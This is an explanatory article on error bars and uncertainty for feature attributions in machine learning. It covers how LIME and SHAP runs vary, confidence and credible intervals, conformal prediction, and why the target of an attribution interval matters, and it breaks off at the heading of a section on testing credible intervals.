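# Uncertainty estimates for feature attributions and saliency maps

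## Attribution scores, intervals and coverage

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. A bank might score loan applications with a model that takes sixteen inputs, or features, and tell a rejected applicant which three had the largest attributions. When the inputs are the pixels of a photograph, the attributions form a picture called a saliency map. The procedure that computes attributions from a trained model is called an explainer. Most explainers return attributions without error bars, but a growing number of methods add them.

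Error bars on attribution scores are useful because the scores can change from one run of an explainer to the next. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on German Credit, a public dataset of about 1,000 loan applicants, and explained its confident rejection of an applicant called Alice. On one run of the explainer, the top three features were her credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. On another, they were her savings, the status of her checking account and her credit history. The two runs shared none of their top three features, although the model, the applicant and the prediction were the same.

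Alice's two top-three lists differ as much as possible, with no features in common. But Hwang and colleagues found that runs disagreed on all four datasets they tested, even where the model was confident, and could disagree even about the top feature. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) explain that this happens because the two most popular explainers, LIME and SHAP, estimate their scores from a random selection of queries to the model, and a new selection gives new scores.

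### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a complicated model by a linear one in the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME first makes random variations of the case, or perturbations, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on each of them. Then it fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to perturbations that lie close to the original. If f is the model and z a perturbation, LIME picks the coefficients φ that minimise

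Σ π(z) · [f(z) − φ·z]²

where the sum runs over all perturbations. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), with D the distance from z to the original case and σ a width that the user sets. The coefficients are the attributions. The original version also caps the number of non-zero coefficients, so that the list stays short enough to read.

In later experiments, LIME's stability across runs depended heavily on its settings, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise". Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, explained one prediction of a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants labelled by whether police rearrested them within two years, and got contradictory attributions from 100 perturbations and from 2,000. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) reports ten runs on a single applicant scored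 by a credit-risk model. Every run produced a different regression line when the settings were badly chosen, but better settings gave a stable explanation in which the applicant's credit bureau score and recent unpaid instalments mattered most. Reruns can also agree fairly closely. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the rank correlation between two LIME runs on unchanged cases was 0.944, where 1 would mean an identical order.

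### The Shapley value and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. For a model, the players are the features, and the payoff v(S) is the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known. Reveal the features one at a time in some order, and note how much each one moves the expected output. The Shapley value of feature i is its average contribution over all possible orders:

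φᵢ = average over orders of [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this rule. The attributions for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output. They showed that, among explanations that are sums of one term per feature, only the Shapley value has this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

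In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) use the example of a moving company whose model outputs 1 ("hire") for men who are good lifters and 0 for everyone else. Of the applicants, 90% are men and 50% are good lifters, and every good lifter is a man. The explainer is applied to a man who lifts well, so the model's output is 1. When a feature is unknown, the explainer fills it in with values from other applicants, the background distribution, and takes the average output as the payoff. With neither feature known, the average is 0.5. If only his gender is known, it stays at 0.5, because half of the filled-in values are "good lifter". If only his lifting ability is known, it rises to 0.9.

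| Order of revealing | Contribution of "male" | Contribution of "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|
| Male, then good lifter | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Good lifter, then male | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The two attributions sum to 0.5, the difference between the model's output of 1 and its average output of 0.5. The model treats its two conditions alike, but the attribution for lifting is nine times as large as the other because good lifters are scarcer than men in the background data. If the explainer fills in missing values using only applicants who match on the known feature, the attributions become 0.028 and 0.472, so what an attribution means depends partly on how missing values are filled in.

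Computing exact Shapley values for 30 features requires evaluating more than 500 million subsets for each feature, so practical explainers sample subsets instead. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses LIME's weighted regression but replaces the distance-based weight. It gives a perturbation that keeps s of the M features a weight of (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With these weights, the regression returns the exact Shapley values when run over all subsets and estimates them when run over a sample.

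The background data are usually a sample too. For each run, Hwang and colleagues drew a new sample of 100 background rows, a size common in the official SHAP tutorials. They could not fully control the sampling of subsets, which may have added to the variation they saw. Some models, such as linear models with independent features, need no sampling. Their attribution for a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so these models are a convenient check on any explainer.

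### Gradients and integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a method that needs less computation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of the network's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel of the image. The size of the derivative measures how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would affect the score. For colour images, the paper keeps the largest absolute value among the colour channels. A single backward pass, the same computation that training uses, produces the whole saliency map.

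A derivative measures only what happens right next to the input, and that can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives x no credit, although x alone took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x:

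IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

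Integrated gradients and the Shapley value share that property but can still give different attributions. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value splits the output equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective", and error bars around the two attributions would not show which one to prefer.

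With a fixed network and baseline, both gradient methods give the same map on every run, so rerunning them shows no uncertainty. Any uncertainty about the map must come from another source, such as how much the map would change if the network were retrained.

### Two kinds of interval

An interval is meaningful only relative to a target, the exact quantity it should contain. For an explainer that uses sampling, one natural target is the attribution it would give with unlimited samples.

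Merrick and Taly build a confidence interval for this target. A Shapley attribution is an average over background cases, so the standard formula gives a 95% interval of the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √N, where N is the number of background cases sampled. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day received an attribution of −10 with 100 background cases. The interval ran from −36 to 15, too wide to tell whether the hour had raised or lowered the prediction. With the full test set as background, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. Because the width shrinks with the square root of N, an interval ten times narrower requires about a hundred times as many cases.

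The 95% in a confidence interval describes the procedure. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals it produces would contain the fixed target, though any single interval either contains the target or misses it.

A credible interval comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a prior distribution over the possible values of the target, updates it with the data, and reports a range that holds 95% of the resulting posterior distribution. The analyst can then give the interpretation most people want, that there is a 95% chance that the attribution lies in the range, as Slack and colleagues do for their Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP. This probability is only as reliable as the prior and the assumed pattern of noise, and 95% credible intervals are not guaranteed to contain their targets 95% of the time.

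### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains its target. A procedure is calibrated if its actual coverage equals its stated coverage. To measure coverage, one builds intervals for many cases whose targets are known and counts how many intervals contain their targets.

The coverage of attribution intervals is difficult to check because the true attributions are hard to know. Slack and colleagues computed intervals from 100 perturbations and used the attributions from 10,000 perturbations as a stand-in for the truth. On German Credit, the 95% intervals contained that stand-in 96.9% of the time for the LIME version and 89.6% for the SHAP version. They call both well calibrated, but the SHAP version's intervals missed about twice as often as they should have.

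Measured coverage is subject to sampling noise. Over 200 independent cases, a perfectly calibrated 95% procedure will usually show coverage between 92% and 98%. Making every interval very wide also produces high coverage, so a coverage figure means little without the interval width.

### Conformal prediction

Both kinds of interval so far depend on assumptions about how the errors behave. Conformal prediction needs far fewer. It sets the width of an interval from the errors that a model made on cases held back from training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic version, split conformal prediction. Suppose that a lender has a model that predicts the loss on each loan in dollars, and wants intervals with 90% coverage:

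1. Fit the model on one part of the past loans.
2. Apply it to 99 other loans, the calibration set, and record the absolute error on each.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the one whose rank is 0.9 × (99 + 1), rounded up if necessary. Here that is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new loan, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

If the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded errors is $1,400, every interval extends $1,400 to either side of the prediction. If the new loan is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are sorted, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than $1,400. This 90% coverage holds even for a poor model, though its large errors make the intervals wide.

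The argument does require exchangeability. A set of cases is exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, so the new case could equally well have been any of the calibration cases. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite list. Loans from a recession are generally not exchangeable with calibration loans from a boom.

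The guarantee is also an average over both new cases and calibration sets, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes explicit. A lender has only one calibration set, so its coverage may be above or below that average. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give the exact distribution of this coverage in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% goal, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, by the same formula, it lies mostly between about 84% and 95%.

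The averaging over new cases matters more to someone like Alice. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Intervals that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B have the stated 90% coverage overall, but are useless to everyone in group B. Coverage at the stated rate for each particular input, called conditional coverage, is a much stronger property. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) restates a known result that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee conditional coverage except with degenerate sets, which in practice are too wide to be useful. A lender can partly address this by calibrating separately within each group it cares about, if it can name the groups in advance and has enough past cases in each.

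## What an interval around an attribution claims to contain

Suppose that a lender explains Alice's rejection by giving her savings an attribution of −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to −0.09. The argument for relying on that interval has two premises:

1. Intervals of this kind contain their target 95% of the time.
2. The target is what the user wants to know.

A user can rely on an interval around an attribution if the interval contains its target at the stated rate and the target is the quantity the user wants to know. Measuring coverage tests only the first condition. The second can fail even when coverage is perfect, because at least five different quantities can serve as the target.

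| Target | Source of the uncertainty | What narrows the interval |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's answer with unlimited queries to a fixed model | Random choice of queries | More queries |
| The explanation of the best possible model | Limited training data | More training data |
| The range of explanations over equally good models | Choice among those models | Grounds for ruling some of them out |
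| The attribution for the correctly measured input | Measurement error | Better measurements |
| The model's "true reasons" | No agreed definition | Nothing, until someone defines the target |

Slack and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about LIME's coefficients shrinks to zero as the number of perturbations, and therefore of model queries, grows. Their method also estimates how far the model's outputs lie from the fitted linear approximation, and this error converges to the mismatch between the approximation and the model. With enough queries, the interval around a coefficient can therefore be narrow even when the approximation describes the model badly.

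In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) choose a different target, the explanation of the model with the lowest expected loss in its class. Nobody has this model, because finding it would take unlimited data. It is the true relationship between inputs and outcomes if the class contains that relationship, and otherwise the best approximation in the class.

Models that are about equally accurate can also have different explanations. *Signal or noise?* compared neural networks that classified electrocardiograms accurately and differed only in their random seeds. Their attribution maps had an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was only 0.57 even for recognising sinus rhythm, a simple task in which only a few segments of the trace should matter. An interval that spans such differences describes how much the models' explanations vary. It may not contain the best model's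 explanation, because the trained models' explanations can all be wrong in the same direction, as they were in a simulation by Marx and colleagues with two highly correlated features.

Measurement error creates uncertainty even if the model is fixed and the explainer exact. Suppose that a linear model adds 0.3 points to a credit score for every $1,000 of income. An error of $5,000 in the recorded income then moves the SHAP attribution for income by 1.5 points. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, generalise this calculation. If every input has a small, independent error with standard deviation σ, the covariance of the attributions is approximately

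σ² · J · Jᵀ

where J holds the derivative of each attribution with respect to each input. The approximation does not always work. When they added noise to images of handwritten digits, the variance of gradient-based maps stopped falling below a certain noise level, although the formula predicts a steady decline towards zero. For a network that predicts the fuel economy of cars, plain gradients did not vary at all under small noise, probably because the network's slope is constant over short distances. An interval of zero width would then reflect the shape of the network, however badly someone had measured the car.

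Many users would probably prefer to know the true reasons for a model's output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows why those reasons are hard to define. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. An accurate model may correct each blood pressure reading for the patient's age, and so give age a non-zero weight even though age alone does not help predict the disease.

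In a simple example, the feature x₁ equals the outcome minus x₂, and x₂ is independent of the outcome. The best model computes x₁ + x₂, which recovers the outcome exactly. The model needs x₂ to do this, but its output is statistically independent of x₂. Whether x₂ counts as a reason for the model's output depends on the definition of "reason", and real datasets contain no ground truth to settle it. Without a definition, nobody can measure how often an interval covers the true attribution.

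### Auditing a model and learning about the world

The target a user needs depends on their question. Marx and colleagues distinguish between using explanations for model auditing, which aims to check or debug a particular trained model, and for scientific inquiry, which aims to learn about the process that generated the data. An auditor might ask how a climate model's predictions depend on CO₂ emissions, whereas a scientist wants to know how far CO₂ emissions explain the temperature itself.

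Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, draw the same distinction and complain that research often conflates the two goals. In one of their examples, a researcher fits a straight line to predict the mathematics grades of students in Portugal from their grades in Portuguese. The slope is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. An auditor of this model needs no interval, because the slope of the fitted line is exactly 0.77. The interval is for the slope in the population the students come from. Even that slope measures only an association, and concluding that better Portuguese causes better mathematics would take further assumptions.

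A scientist who relies on an auditor's interval will be overconfident, because it leaves out variation across training samples. An auditor reviewing Alice's rejection can be underconfident if they use the scientist's interval, because the lender rejected her with one particular model, and disagreement among models it never used does not weaken the evidence about that one.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

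Choosing between auditing and inquiry still does not determine the target. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a two-feature example that also works with slightly different numbers. The model f = x₁ ignores x₂, but in the data x₂ always equals x₁, and both have a mean of 0. SHAP is used to explain the model's output of 1 when both features equal 1.

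The answer depends on how SHAP fills in unknown features. In the hiring example, drawing values from all applicants was marginal replacement, and drawing them only from applicants who matched on the known feature was conditional replacement.

| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

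The two methods differ only when x₂ alone is known. Under marginal replacement, x₂ never changes the expected output, so the attributions are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Under conditional replacement, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 each.

An explainer can compute both answers exactly, so each has an interval of zero width that always contains its own target. For x₁, one interval is at 1 and the other is at 0.5. More queries cannot make them agree, because they have different targets.

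Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement. They hold that a model's inputs are the causes of its output, whatever the causal relations among the real-world quantities, so an explanation should measure what happens when someone sets one input and leaves the others alone. Changing x₂ does not affect this model's output, so by their argument x₂ should have an attribution of zero. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the choice matters in a fairness analysis, because conditional replacement can give a large attribution to a feature that the model is forbidden to use and does not use.

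Marginal replacement queries the model on impossible cases, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland rejected it for risk management for this reason, since it can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes how crediting features that the model does not use directly can help reveal an undesirable proxy, as in redlining, where lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. But this approach requires modelling how the features are related, which can introduce errors of its own.

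Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right choice depends on the application. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from a US health survey, leaving out body mass index. Marginal replacement gave body mass index no credit, and conditional replacement gave it some because it correlates with features in the model. They then compared the two on tasks:

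- For a loan model, they set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.
- For gene data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

The loan result is almost true by definition, because in a linear model the marginal attribution is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. The gene result is more informative, but it depended partly on the choice of model. The first model used a few genes from each correlated group. When Chen and colleagues used a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the marginal attributions were spread over those genes too.

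An auditor who suspects that a feature is a proxy for race has reason to want conditional attributions, so the choice between marginal and conditional attributions doesn't depend only on whether the user is an auditor or a scientist.

The same example shows what can go wrong with targets that involve several models. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, every model of the form a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ predicts exactly as well as f, so there is no single best model to explain. Marginal replacement gives x₁ an attribution of a, which can be any number, so the range of attributions over equally good models is unlimited. Conditional replacement gives both features 0.5 in every one of these models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related general result, that with collinear features no ranking can be faithful, stable across models and complete at the same time.

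### The impossibility theorems

Users usually ask which features are important, rather than asking for a specific quantity such as the marginal Shapley value. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that this question is too vague to single out one attribution method. They contrast importance with computability, another intuitive idea, for which several mathematicians proposed definitions that turned out to be equivalent. Different methods for measuring feature importance, however, give very different numbers.

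A user can ask a more definite question, such as what the model would do if one feature changed a little. Alice may want to know whether a higher income would raise her score, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

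Their theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Completeness is the familiar property that attributions add up to the output minus its average over a baseline distribution. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. The proof also needs two assumptions:

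- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviours in question inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the case and any number, some model in the class behaves that way and receives that number as its attribution. With a single feature, for example, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average of f. Raising f far from x raises the average and so lowers the attribution, without changing the model's behaviour near x. A model whose score rises with income near Alice can therefore have the same attribution as one whose score falls.

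Therefore, no test based on the attribution alone can reliably tell the two models apart. In the worst case over models, such a test's true positive rate is no higher than its false positive rate, so it does no better than random guessing. The theorems concern exact attributions, so even an interval with zero width and perfect coverage would not help, because for these questions its target is not what the user wants to know.

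Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst-case problem also appears in networks trained on real data, using five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks and 20 test cases per dataset. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output varied strongly. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the answers little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to random guessing. The results suggest that the problem is not confined to contrived models, although the experiments used only simple rules based on an attribution's sign and size, and a better rule might extract more information.

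### Narrower questions that attributions can answer

Attributions can still be useful for narrower, well-specified tasks. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour correctly. For example, marginal SHAP directly shows how a linear model's output would change if one feature moved to its average. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently small changes to a feature, the gradient always distinguishes models that respond noticeably from models that barely respond.

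Once the question is this precise, though, querying the model may be simpler than using an attribution. To find out whether a feature matters, one can try random values of it near the current one and see whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount ε. Suppose that the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and that the values extend a distance δ from the current one. For a single feature, n queries then detect a real effect of size ε with a probability of at least

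1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and they never report an effect where there is none. In an example with a watermark of ten pixels and L = 1, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries detect a change of more than 1% in the output over 90% of the time. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this approach suits small, specific questions.

As a general approach, Haufe and colleagues recommend finding out what users need to know, defining it formally, and only then designing a method. An interval for a quantity chosen this way can still have poor coverage, but at least its target is relevant to the user.

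### Explaining why a prediction is uncertain

An interval around an attribution describes the uncertainty of an explanation, whereas an uncertainty attribution measures how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty of a prediction. Schiller and Chiaburu (2026) use the term "uncertainty attribution" in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*.

*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to the width of a conformal prediction interval. For each set of features, the method trains a model on those features alone and records the width of its interval. Suppose a lender's interval for the loss on a loan is $2,800 wide with all the features and $5,000 wide with none. The attributions then add up to −$2,200. A share of −$900 for income would mean that including income narrows the interval by $900, averaged over the orders in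 which the lender might add the features.

Basic split conformal prediction gives every loan an interval of the same width, so these attributions are also the same for every loan. They can explain why Alice's prediction is unusually uncertain only if the lender uses a version whose interval width varies from loan to loan.

Uncertainty attributions can also have sampling error. Computing them exactly for ten features requires training 1,024 models, so Il Idrissi and colleagues also provide an approximation that samples the feature orders at random, with statistical guarantees on the error. An interval around such an estimate is meant to contain yet another quantity, each feature's exact share of the width.

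## Sampling error when the model is fixed

An explainer that queries a fixed model at random has sampling error, the gap between the attribution it returns and the one it would return after unlimited queries. This is the easiest kind of uncertainty to put an interval around, because the analyst controls the random draws and can always make more. The interval helps the analyst judge whether one feature really outranks another and, if that is unclear, how many more queries to make.

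### Standard errors for Shapley values

Merrick and Taly build the simplest interval from the standard error over background cases. It is centred on the average of attributions that each come from comparing the case being explained with one background case. In the bicycle-rental model, the wide interval for the hour of the day implies that these attributions had a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, although the prediction was only 210.

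The hour's average attribution was close to zero because large positive and negative values cancelled out, yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the single comparisons. A narrow interval around the average would be correct, but it could still mislead a user into thinking the hour hardly matters.

With many features, the explainer also has to estimate each comparison from a random sample of feature orders. Merrick and Taly show that one interval can cover both sources of error if the explainer draws new orders for each background case and applies the same formula to the noisier results. The estimator must be unbiased, meaning correct on average. Averaging over random orders is unbiased, but nobody knows whether Kernel SHAP's regression is.

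Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, trace the difficulty to two quantities in the regression. The matrix A records how often each pair of features appears together in the sampled subsets, and the vector b combines the subsets with the model's outputs. Kernel SHAP estimates both from the same sample, so their errors interact. But A doesn't depend on the model and has an exact formula. Covert and Lee's unbiased version uses the exact A and estimates only b, which is a plain average. The central limit theorem then gives the approximate covariance of the attributions:

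C · Cov(z·v(z)) · Cᵀ / n

Here z is a list of ones and zeros that marks the features in a sampled subset, v(z) is the expected output for that subset, n is the number of subsets, and C is a fixed matrix computed from A.

The unbiased version has stronger theoretical guarantees but is less precise. To reach the same error as ordinary Kernel SHAP, it needed 24 to 36 times as many subsets on three datasets and about 1,270 times as many on German Credit. The ordinary version's bias was negligible, so Covert and Lee recommend it, although its interval is rougher. To estimate the variance of a run with n subsets, the explainer computes separate attributions from small batches of m subsets and multiplies their covariance by m/n. If batches of 500 subsets give an attribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, a run of 50,000 should have one of 0.003. This assumes that the variance shrinks in proportion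 to 1/n, which held in their experiments but is hard to prove.

Covert and Lee use the same estimate to decide when to stop sampling, which they do once the largest standard deviation falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. Reducing it from 3% to 1% of the gap takes nine times as many subsets in total. They also found that pairing every sampled subset with its complement, the set of all the other features, made ordinary Kernel SHAP about nine times faster on average. Their main experiments checked speed and how accurately they could forecast the number of subsets needed, but not the coverage of the intervals.

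Sampling error in Kernel SHAP comes from interactions between features. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that if the features' contributions simply add up, the regression returns the exact answer once the sampled subsets vary enough to determine every coefficient. With too little variety, the regression can fail. In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) reran several explainers on a synthetic dataset with 100 features, and Kernel SHAP's intervals averaged about 10⁴⁴ wide. The most likely explanation is a numerical failure of this kind.

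### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by resampling existing data. For Kernel SHAP, it draws subsets with replacement from those already evaluated, refits the regression, and repeats this a few hundred times. The standard deviation of each attribution across the refits approximates its sampling error without any new model queries.

The ordinary bootstrap doesn't account for the number of subsets being finite. Five features have only 32 subsets, and an explainer that evaluates all of them computes the attributions exactly, but the bootstrap would still show variation. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) corrects this for explainers that never draw the same subset twice. If the explainer has evaluated n of N subsets, each evaluated subset appears once in a bootstrap sample with probability n/N, and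 otherwise is equally likely to appear twice or not at all. With 20 of 40 subsets evaluated, on average ten appear once, five appear twice and five don't appear. With all 40 evaluated, every subset appears exactly once and the estimated error is zero.

Aanes compared bootstrap standard deviations with the actual spread over 300 reruns for a linear model that predicts life expectancy. With 16 features and 402 of the 65,536 subsets, the new bootstrap matched the actual spread closely. The bootstrap built into shapr, an R package for conditional Shapley values, gave standard deviations that were too small for most features, so intervals based on them would be too narrow. With five features, shapr's standard deviations were sometimes slightly too large and the new method's slightly too small.

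Some users cannot query the model at all. An outside auditor may have only a log of past inputs and outputs. For this situation, Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, propose the following procedure:

1. Find the logged cases closest to the one being explained, for example the nearest 40.
2. Fit a polynomial to a random subset of them, for example 90%.
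3. Record the polynomial's slope at the case for each feature, or its change over a fixed step.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

The 95% here is not a coverage rate, and Ahn and colleagues do not present it as one. The width depends heavily on the size of the subsets. For a simple average, random subsets containing 90% of the cases overlap so much that they vary only a third as much as fresh samples would. Subsets containing half of the cases vary about as much as fresh samples.

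Ahn and colleagues therefore compared methods by their coverage at a given interval width, using a simulated model whose true slopes they knew. Standard regression intervals gained little coverage beyond about 80%, however wide they became, while the bootstrap's coverage continued to improve. BayesLIME, the Bayesian version of LIME by Slack and colleagues, also stayed below about 80% unless its intervals were impractically wide. BayesLIME was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it normally makes its own queries near the case but here had to use the log. An auditor with a real log doesn't know the true slopes, so they cannot tell what coverage their settings give.

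### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP turn the weighted regressions of LIME and Kernel SHAP into Bayesian ones, so that a single run gives both attributions and credible intervals. They assume that the model's output for a perturbation z is

f(z) = φ·z + ε, where ε ~ Normal(0, τ²/π(z))

As before, φ contains the attributions and π(z) is the weight of the perturbation, which BayesLIME takes from LIME and BayesSHAP takes from Kernel SHAP. A larger weight means a smaller error variance, so the perturbation has more influence on the fit. The error ε is the mismatch between the model being explained and its linear approximation. The method treats this mismatch as random, even though the model usually gives the same output for the same input.

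The priors are

φ | τ² ~ Normal(0, τ²I) and τ² ~ scaled inverse-χ²(n₀, σ₀²)

The prior on φ centres every attribution on zero. The prior on τ² acts like n₀ earlier observations with an average squared error of σ₀². Slack and colleagues set both n₀ and σ₀² to about one millionth, so this prior has almost no influence.

To get the posterior, put the N perturbations in the rows of a matrix Z, the model's outputs in a vector Y, and the weights on the diagonal of a matrix Π. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior on φ gives an exponential whose exponent is −1/(2τ²) times

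(Y − Zφ)ᵀΠ(Y − Zφ) + φᵀφ

Completing the square turns this into (φ − φ̂)ᵀV⁻¹(φ − φ̂) plus a term that does not involve φ, with

V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀΠY

For a given τ², the attributions therefore have a normal posterior with mean φ̂ and covariance τ²V. The mean is the usual weighted regression estimate with a slight pull towards zero, which comes from the I in V. The data also supply an estimate of τ²:

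s² = [(Y − Zφ̂)ᵀΠ(Y − Zφ̂) + φ̂ᵀφ̂] / N

Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about τ² replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, which is almost the same with 100 or more perturbations. The 95% credible interval for feature i is then approximately

φ̂ᵢ ± 1.96 · s · √Vᵢᵢ

More queries shrink V but not s, which settles at the size of the mismatch. Slack and colleagues report the mismatch separately, through the posterior distribution of ε. This distribution is centred on zero with scale s, and they use its density at zero to score the quality of the explanation. They also used the score to pick explanations for a small user study. The score is about 4 when s = 0.1 and about 2 when s = 0.2. Because it is a density, it can exceed 1 and depends on the units of the output.

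### How many more queries to make

The width of the interval can be predicted before the queries are made. Suppose that each perturbation switches every feature on or off with equal probability. A feature of this kind has a variance of ¼, so Vᵢᵢ is approximately 4/(π̄N), where π̄ is the average weight. The variance of the attribution is then about 4s²/(π̄N). After S initial queries, Slack and colleagues estimate the number still needed as

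G = 4s² / [π̄ · (W/1.96)²] − S

where W is the width that the user wants for a 95% interval.

With S = 200 initial queries, s² = 0.01, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.02, the first term is 0.04 / (0.5 × 0.000104), or about 768, so the explainer needs 569 more queries after rounding up.

Slack and colleagues describe W as the maximum width of the interval, but it is the half-width. After 769 queries, the standard deviation of the attribution is about 0.0102, and 1.96 times that is 0.02, so the interval extends 0.02 to either side and is 0.04 wide. A user who wants a total width of 0.02 must enter W = 0.01, which raises the number of further queries to 2,874. The paper also calls s² a sum of squared errors, although its formula divides by the number of perturbations. Entering the sum in this example would make the total number of queries 200 times too large.

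In a test on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, the requested widths agreed well with the widths obtained, so the experiment presumably measured half-widths too. The number of queries needed ranged across images from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at tighter ones.

Madaan and colleagues also found that LIME's feature rankings barely changed across reruns for about 69% of the cases in a diabetes dataset, but for only 28% in their synthetic dataset. Because cases differ this much, a fixed number of queries will be too many for some and too few for others. Within a case, large attributions were no more precise than small ones. The correlation between a feature's attribution and its spread across runs was 0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on the synthetic data.

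### Testing the credible intervals

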